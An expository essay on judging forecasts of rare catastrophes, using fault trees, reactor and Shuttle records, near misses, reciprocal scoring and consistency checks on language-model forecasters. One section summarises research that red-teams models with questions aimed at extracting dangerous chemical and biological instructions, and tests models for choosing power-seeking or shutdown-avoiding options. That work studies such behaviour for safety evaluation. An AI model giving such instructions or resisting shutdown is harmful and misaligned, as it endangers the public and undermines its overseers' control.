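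It is also safe to select cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. The minister can look up every time an adviser warned of a high risk of any kind and count how many warnings came true.

### The size of the loss

A yes-or-no forecast of a pandemic that kills more than 10 million people treats 11 million deaths and a billion deaths as the same outcome. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks a good record on such questions is therefore a poor guide to real decisions. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall because a fall, though less likely, could be very large. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

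For a loss X and a threshold K, the expected loss from cases beyond the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from K upwards.

A yes-or-no forecast provides only the first term, which is the probability multiplied by the loss at the threshold. The second term accounts for losses above the threshold. With thin tails, it is comparatively small when K is high. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), with α above 1, the two terms sum to α/(α − 1) times the first, which is 1.5 times when α is 3 and 11 times when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the size of the loss.

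The earlier comparison between laboratories and nets used only the first term, because it assumed that the pandemic would kill exactly 10 million people. On that assumption, the sceptical adviser's probability of 1 in 100,000 implied that the laboratory programme would save 100 lives on average. If α is 2, pandemics that pass 10 million deaths kill 20 million on average, so the programme saves 200 lives, still fewer than the 1,000 saved by the nets. If α is 0.5 and deaths can't exceed a world population of 8 billion, such pandemics kill about 560 million on average. The programme then saves about 5,600 lives and becomes the better choice, even though the adviser's probability is the same.

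In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend forecasting tournaments against a later version of this criticism. They say that the tournaments in which superforecasters made their name were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle, and never to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and his colleagues accept that the benefits of their methods probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though at the time nobody had tested where that happens.

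By one rough estimate, superforecasters who want to predict half of the events that will happen must accept false alarms in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If that skill carried over fully to an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, superforecasters would still raise about 320 false alarms for every correct one.

But Tetlock and colleagues argue that critics can't do without probabilities either. Taleb wants strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, and accepts that some claims about such risks are frivolous. Somebody has to decide which ones are frivolous by judging how likely each is. Otherwise, anyone who can imagine a disaster could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

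Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, reply that decision-makers should study the whole shape of the distribution and the process that produces it. They put α for pandemics well below 1. They also note that the chance of passing a threshold and the expected loss beyond it can move in opposite directions, as when large losses become rarer but much worse. Their conclusion that skill at forecasting the chance provides no information about the expected loss is too strong, because the expected loss is the chance multiplied by the average size of the losses beyond the threshold. If the minister's advisers agreed about how many people such pandemics kill, their hundredfold disagreement about the chance would still make their estimates of expected deaths differ a hundredfold. But we can't tell from an adviser's record on yes-or-no questions whether the adviser is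 right about the sizes of the losses.

The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities would change anything. Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the change crosses the break-even probability for something the government could do. The advisers' estimates fall on opposite sides of the minister's break-even probability, which is 1 in 10,000 if such a pandemic kills 10 million people. The superforecasters' record comes from events that seemed at least a thousand times as likely as that.

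## Estimating a rare catastrophe from its parts and near misses

The minister's pandemic has never happened, but some of the events that could lead to it have. Laboratory workers sometimes catch the viruses they study, and hospitals sometimes fail to isolate an infectious patient. An analyst can use records to estimate roughly how often each of these events happens, then combine the estimates into one for the pandemic. An evaluator can also score forecasts of these smaller events.

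### A three-step fault tree

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. Where several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them would be enough, the analyst adds them, which is accurate enough if they are small. For simplicity, suppose that the pandemic can start only in a laboratory and that three things must go wrong:

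1. A worker catches a dangerous virus, which happens about once in ten years.
2. The laboratory fails to isolate the worker, which happens 1 time in 100.
3. Health officials fail to stop the outbreak that follows, which also happens 1 time in 100.

The yearly chance of the pandemic is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is the sceptical adviser's figure.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the failures are independent, so that failing to isolate the worker makes it no more likely that officials will fail to stop the outbreak. But suppose the laboratory and the officials use the same test to find infected people. A strain that the test can't detect would defeat both safeguards at once. If each safeguard fails with probability p, and a share s of its failures come from undetectable strains, the chance that both fail is roughly

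s × p + (1 − s)² × p².

| Share of failures with the shared cause | Chance that both safeguards fail | Yearly chance of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 925 | 1 in 9,250 |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each safeguard's failure rate is the same in every row, so the two advisers could agree on those rates and still disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of the pandemic. Even if only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, that probability rises above the break-even point of 1 in 10,000, and laboratory safety becomes a better choice than bed nets.

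*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how a contractor in the 1960s put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The US Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, did not believe the numbers and attributed the error to failures with a shared cause, such as one maintenance mistake disabling two pumps.

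### The reactor record

The first full estimate for American reactors was in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. A later NRC guide to such estimates compares calculated risks with the accidents that have happened. The last column below shows how many accidents would be expected at the 1975 rate.

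| Reactors | Years of operation | Core-damage accidents | Predicted accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, water-cooled | 3,840 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Worldwide | 15,400 | 6 | 0.77 |

The American accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. If the study's 1975 estimate was right, there was about a 17% chance of at least one such accident, so the accident is only mild evidence that the estimate was too low. From the American record alone, the NRC calculates that the true rate probably lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250, a range that includes the 1975 estimate.

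Six accidents worldwide are much harder to explain by chance. But three happened at Fukushima in Japan, where one tsunami disabled several reactors, and two others involved reactor types the study did not cover. The NRC also objects to pooling reactors at all, because they differ in design and operators have made many safety improvements. Together, the records suggest that the 1975 figure was somewhat low, but it was far closer than the contractor's estimates.

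The list of possible accidents was also incomplete. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's method but found that it understated the uncertainty and did not deal properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. Bartel notes that the study had correctly identified small leaks of cooling water as a serious danger, and such a leak led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. But for the plant it examined that was most like Three Mile Island, the study left out the possibility that operators might misread an instrument and turn off the pumps they needed.

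### The Space Shuttle record

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA managers thought the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a news report on collectSPACE. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. There were so many flights that two disasters were enough to settle a thousandfold disagreement.

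NASA analysts later estimated what the risk had been at different stages of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that they used the latest model of the shuttle's possible failures and what they had learned from 30 years of flights. According to the news report, they estimated a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger.

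At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, but it had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one. If the later analysis is right, even the engineers greatly underestimated the danger of the early flights, and their figure is close to the loss rate for the whole program only because later flights were safer. But the later analysts had the advantage of knowing what had destroyed both shuttles.

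### What counts as a near miss

Near misses are more common than disasters and can provide evidence sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them precursors. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a fault counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. The same threshold usually applies to an event that forces a reactor to shut down, though some plants have a higher one. A precursor is "significant" if the chance reaches 1 in 1,000.

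To calculate the chance, analysts take a model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the incident as failed, and give everything else its usual probability of failing, even if it worked that day. The highest figure on the NRC's list of significant precursors, 30%, is for a 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco plant in California. An instrument failure cut off the normal water supply to the steam generators, and false readings then led operators to delay starting the emergency supply.

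The result depends on the model. Suppose a worker in the minister's example catches a dangerous virus and the laboratory isolates them in time. If the two safeguards fail independently, the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the pandemic. If they always fail together, it had a 1 in 100 chance. Studying the near miss therefore doesn't remove the problem of shared causes.

### Fragile or robust?

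A near miss can make a system look both fragile and robust. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, two circuit breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically both failed, and an operator shut it down by hand within about three seconds. The same thing happened three days later. Both times, the same mechanical fault had jammed both breakers. Someone could cite these events to show that the manual backup worked twice, or that having two breakers was little better than having one.

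The pessimist has the stronger evidence. If the breakers failed independently, each 1 time in 1,000, both would fail once in a million attempts, so two double failures in three days are overwhelming evidence of a shared cause. Two successful manual shutdowns are much less informative, because they would be likely even if operators failed 1 time in 10.

The same reasoning applies to the worker the laboratory isolated. Suppose one adviser expects an infection every ten years and another expects one every year. A single infection in the first year favours the second adviser by about 4 to 1. If they also disagree about whether isolation fails 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 5, the successful isolation favours the lower failure rate by only about 1.2 to 1. So the incident should usually make the minister more worried, even though the safeguard worked. By the rule of three, she would need about 300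 isolations without a failure to be confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

Near misses can also provide a rough check on the models. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors since the Three Mile Island accident, and their chances of core damage add up to about 0.11. None led to core damage, as one would expect. But if the true chances had been five times as high, the chance of no core damage would still have been about 58%.

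In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to estimate the rate of core damage, mainly at Western reactors. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate similar to estimates from plant models. This is reassuring, but their method also uses parts of those models, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

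### Extending the curve from moderate cases

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the largest outcomes in a sample to estimate the chance of even larger ones. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a much shorter record. It works because, under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If the sample reaches far enough into the tail, an analyst can fit the right shape to the largest outcomes and extend it beyond them.

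Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this approach to AI systems. A developer may test a model on a thousand questions before releasing it to users who ask billions. Even if the model gives no harmful answers in the test, some questions may have a small chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues estimated that chance for each test question, then used the ten highest estimates to predict the worst cases among many more questions.

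Suppose the riskiest 1 question in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halved when the questions became ten times rarer. Under the pattern Jones and colleagues used, the exponent would keep halving, so the riskiest 1 in 10,000 would have at least a 10⁻² chance and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least a 10⁻¹ chance, or 10%. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem before seeing any harmful answers.

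They tested the method on questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 questions, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against larger sets. Most of these tests measured the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the results for all the test questions, not just the riskiest. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100. The last two rows are for forecasts from 1,000 questions.

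| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance for any one question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a set chance | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Underestimates give developers false reassurance, and the extreme-value method underestimated the highest chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

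The method also worked fairly well in a test of whether different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a real task.

These tests show that the method can extrapolate to a much larger number of similar questions, but Jones and colleagues did not study how it would perform if users changed their questions after seeing what the model refused. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst cases among unseen questions. It randomly divided 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them. Many of the "unseen" questions were therefore probably rewordings of ones already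 tested.

The method would be much less reliable for the minister's pandemic, because there are far fewer past outbreaks to fit a curve to, and an engineered virus might not follow that curve.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these methods produce a probability that is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that a journal published in 2010, show why this matters most for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

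P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

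The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can arise in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case or in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

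One objection is that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could provide reassurance. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if both arguments rely on the same mistaken theory, they can fail together, just as the minister's two safeguards can.

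The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be two in a billion. This matters in the debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that the chance of an error in the estimate must be much larger. This is a good reason to doubt the figure, but it doesn't show that the accelerator is dangerous, because most flaws in the argument would not make a disaster likely.

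The other adviser's estimate gives the minister a better basis for the second number. Suppose the sceptic admits a 10% chance that his fault tree is wrong and the other adviser's figure of 1 in 1,000 is right. His overall estimate should then be 0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 9,200. That is above the break-even probability, so by his own reasoning he should recommend laboratory safety.

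### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that records of past catastrophes will also lead people to underestimate the frequency of events that would have prevented anyone from being here to count them, such as huge asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

Suppose a giant asteroid hits 50 of 100 Earth-like planets, and nine in ten of those impacts prevent intelligent life from surviving or evolving. Observers then exist on the 50 planets that escaped and on five that were hit. Only five of these 55 planets, or about 9%, have such an impact in their past, although the true rate was 50%. If every impact prevented intelligent life, no observers would find an impact in their own planet's history.

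Critics reply that survival is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if the yearly chance of human extinction had been 1 in 1,000, our species would almost certainly not have lasted 200,000 years. If it had been 1 in 1,000,000, our species would have had about an 82% chance of surviving that long. On the critics' view, our survival strongly favours the lower figure.

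The disagreement is about whether to count worlds where everyone died. If we count only worlds with observers, those observers will find that humanity has survived whether the risk was high or low, so they can't use its survival to estimate the risk. If we also count the worlds where everyone died, survival is much more likely when the risk is low, so it is evidence of low risk. The firing squad example is a good reason to count those worlds.

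Some evidence avoids the dispute, such as the Moon's craters, which record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. The bias is also tiny for the minister's pandemic, because 10 million deaths would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to record it.

### Earlier events that would change the estimate

Even if nobody can test a long-run estimate directly, an adviser can say in advance which earlier events would change it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such events for the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, on which the tournament's superforecasters and experts had disagreed widely. In interviews, they asked 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters which plausible events would significantly change their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 questions with clear tests for whether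 each event had happened. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

A good question has a reasonable chance of a surprising answer, and that answer would change the estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 5.5%, while its absence would lower it to 0.5%. On average, the estimate would move up or down by 0.9 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the average move is about 0.1 points. Asking about the first event is therefore much more useful.

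McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Among those with answers due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. That question scored only 6.3% of the maximum, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

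The superforecasters tended to expect to learn most from questions about concrete harm. Compared with them, the specialists put more weight on whether developers had made advanced AI systems reliably follow human intentions. But the samples were small, and the specialists were chosen partly for their strong concern about AI. Another limitation is that the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do when the answers arrive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this from 2030.

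The minister could use the method much sooner. Her advisers might agree about how often each safeguard fails but disagree about whether both fail for the same reason. She could arrange a surprise drill with a harmless sample that the standard test can't detect. Beforehand, she could ask each adviser how likely the sample is to get past both safeguards, and how each result would change their estimate of the pandemic's probability. She would learn within weeks whether the sample got past both.

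## Scoring answers by agreement and consistency

A surprise drill can test the laboratory's safeguards, but it can't show whether the foreign charity would have bought the nets or what today's preschoolers will earn at forty. Two other tests don't require a known outcome, so they apply to counterfactuals, distant effects and rare catastrophes. One scores an adviser on how well they predict what other good forecasters will say. The other checks whether an adviser's answers to several related questions can all be right.

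### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person's reward depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100.

Take the adviser who privately thinks the charity is 95% likely to step in, but says 20% so that the minister will buy the nets and never find out. Suppose the other team's median is 90%. The squared gaps are then

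honest: (0.95 − 0.90)² = 0.0025

lie: (0.20 − 0.90)² = 0.49.

The minister can calculate both, whatever she decides to buy.

The method depends on the other team trying to find the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Once they all give the same one of these answers, nobody has a reason to switch, because switching would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too so that they can predict her answer and match it.

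People who can't talk to each other can therefore coordinate on the truth, because careful research should lead them all towards it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But the example assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same figure. If the best available model of pandemics is wrong, Anna, Bob and Charlie could all reach the same wrong figure and still win.

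### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. The prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes in one group, to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's in another, and to people drawn at random in the third. Seventeen superforecasters also took part. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where lower is better and the random-prize group's mean is zero.

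| Group | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who tried to match the outcomes, and both groups did significantly better than people with no reason to be accurate. On the full set of percentiles, the group matching outcomes did slightly but significantly better than the group matching superforecasters. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to try. But the questions concerned familiar quantities less than a month ahead, and participants had a link to past data for each one, so the superforecasters' answers were likely to be close to the truth. Nobody can assume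 that of forecasts about a pandemic that has never happened.

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They estimated the number as things stood, then again under each of 13 policies, assuming that the government introduced the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That wording avoids confusing a policy's effects with the conditions that prompt it, as when bed nets appear to increase deaths because the minister buys them in bad seasons.

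The teams ranked the policies by expected lives saved in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in the pooled forecasts.

The teams' forecasts of the death toll were much too low. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000 deaths. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. The estimate of 40,000 lives saved could still be right, but nobody can check it. Later research also found that banning only large gatherings does relatively little. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

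In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not.

### A famous wrong number

When answers are scored by agreement, a shared error can score as well as the truth. Suppose a famous report says that preschool raises yearly earnings at age forty by $1,000. A forecaster does her own research, which she considers equally reliable, and gets $2,000. Her honest estimate is the average, $1,500.

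To win the prize, she has to predict the other team's answers. Her best guess at the truth is $1,500, so she expects their research to average $1,500. If they answer halfway between their research and the famous figure of $1,000, their answers will average $1,250, so she should say $1,250. But they can reason in the same way and move closer to $1,000. She should then say $1,125, and so on until everybody repeats the famous figure. If each forecaster cares as much about the truth as about the prize, the process stops earlier, and she says about $1,333.

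Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved a general result of this kind in 2014. As Karger and colleagues describe it, paying two people to agree elicits what is common knowledge between them. In Karger and colleagues' own mathematical model, everyone instead honestly reports what they found. But the model assumes that the forecasters start with no shared information about the answer, so they have no famous report to coordinate on.

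Karger and colleagues' main reply is that large teams that share information internally are likely to find whatever one person finds. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure study, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the study should therefore expect the other team to use it. Karger and colleagues also argue that forecasters with excellent records have little reason to expect bias from one another.

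This works well for evidence that somebody could find, but it doesn't help if all the published studies share a flaw. In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and say the problem is worst for the effects of policies, which nobody can check. They propose giving the teams explanations that have already improved forecasts on questions whose answers can be checked, and treating agreement as an imperfect stand-in for accuracy.

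The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who better predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth of them who predicted others' views best. The median was 3% among all AI specialists and 0.24% among their top fifth, though that group was only five people.

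These results don't show that the lower estimates are better. People often assume that others think as they do, so those with unusual views tend to predict other people's answers badly. Most of the estimates were close to zero, so the unusual ones were mainly high, and the people who gave them would tend to score badly even if they were right. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of its risks. Superforecasters also scored better because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

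An older method makes room for unpopular answers. The behavioural economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of people correctly say that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, while 60% think it is. Those who know the right answer often also know that the mistake is common. If the typical prediction is that only 25% will say no, the scores are

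no: ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47

yes: ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22.

Someone paid to match the majority would have said yes. The truth serum can reward a better-informed minority only if one exists. Its theory also assumes a large group of people who interpret evidence in the same way. It is designed to encourage honest answers, which may still be wrong.

### Why AI models are weak independent witnesses

The minister could ask ten AI models instead of two teams of people and might be reassured if they agreed, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the second model always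 copies the first, that figure stays at 70%.

Real models fall in between. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when from different developers. Most models learn from much the same text, and some train on the outputs of other models.

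The formula for correlated questions in a backtest also applies to correlated models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, ten models provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that figure above two. A minister who averaged the models' forecasts in the Freeciv tests would have kept their shared error about collapsing treasuries.

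Reciprocal scoring would be especially misleading here, since two copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly even if both were wrong. Disagreement between models is more informative because it shows that at least one is wrong.

### Answers that cannot all be right

A consistency check needs only one adviser. Suppose one says there is a 4% chance of a severe pandemic within five years and a 3% chance within ten. Any pandemic that starts within five years also starts within ten, so the second figure can't be lower than the first.

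If the adviser were willing to bet at these odds, someone could make a certain profit. They would buy a contract from the adviser for 3 cents that pays $1 if a pandemic starts within ten years, and sell the adviser one for 4 cents that pays $1 if a pandemic starts within five. If no pandemic starts within ten years, they keep the 1-cent difference. They also keep it if one starts within five years, because the two $1 payments cancel out. If one starts in years six to ten, they make $1.01.

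People do make such mistakes. Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 report of forecasters who put the chance of war in the next three years below the chance in each of those years. These estimates contradict each other, unlike a ten-year risk that is only too low to fit a constant yearly rate.

Conditional probabilities allow another check. Suppose an adviser gives these three answers about the next ten years:

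- The chance that a new virus escapes from a laboratory is 10%.
- If one escapes, the chance that it causes a severe pandemic is 5%.
- The chance that a virus escapes and causes a severe pandemic is 2%.

The first two answers multiply to 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, so the third is four times too high to fit them. But the check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The adviser could restore consistency by lowering the 2% to 0.5%, raising the 5% to 20% or raising the 10% to 40%, and the minister would get very different advice depending on which one the adviser changed.

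### Measuring inconsistency

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit it would offer. They treat the forecasts as prices set by a dealer who adjusts them after each trade, and calculate the largest profit that someone could guarantee whatever happened. If an adviser gives probabilities a and b to two wordings of the same question, the violation is

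−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

The violation is zero when a and b are equal. An adviser fails the check if the violation is 0.01 or more, which is about what answers of 50% and 60% produce. For the conditional check, a is the product of the first two probabilities and b is the adviser's stated chance that both events happen.

That threshold is too lenient for rare catastrophes. The answers about the escaped virus have a violation of only 0.005, so they pass despite a fourfold mismatch. An adviser who answered 1 in 1,000 to one wording of a question and 1 in 100,000 to another would score 0.0008 and pass, although those figures lead to opposite recommendations about laboratory safety. The minister would do better to compare ratios when probabilities are small.

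Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasts from eight language models, the newest from 2024. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks that its probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to 100%.

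They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions that had answers. In this table, a correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters were less accurate in exact proportion to their inconsistency.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities multiply out | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of two events together fits their separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
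| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A question and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy closely, but some of the other checks barely did. A second measure, which allows for the random variation expected in forecasts, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the relationship. Even the models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues also tested few models and excluded any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

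If inconsistency caused the errors, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. They asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent set that would have guaranteed a trader the most profit. For example, answers of 70% and 40% to two wordings of a question would both become about 55%. The repaired forecasts did better on the check used to repair them, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate. The method doesn't use any information about which original answer was closer to the truth, so it may make a good answer worse.

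These tests used questions whose answers were known within months. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which will show whether consistent forecasters are more accurate over several years.

### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes two consistency checks, because the answer doesn't change with the wording and the answers to a question and its opposite add up to 100%. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. But no set of consistency checks can detect the error of a forecaster who starts with a complete but mistaken picture of the world and works out every answer from it correctly.

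A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the adviser may still be more accurate than a consistent rival. If the true chance of an event is 2%, an adviser who gives it 2% and its opposite 97% is inconsistent, but much closer than one who gives both 50%. Small mismatches may also be noise, because a model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Large and frequent failures are a better reason to distrust an adviser, especially when the answers fall on both sides of the break-even probability.

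The minister's two advisers could both pass every consistency check, even though at least one of them is wrong. The sceptic treats the safeguards against an outbreak as independent and gets a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. The other adviser thinks the safeguards always fail together and gets 1 in 1,000. Each adviser's component probabilities multiply to exactly the overall figure they give.

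## Giving and taking advice when a premise stays untested

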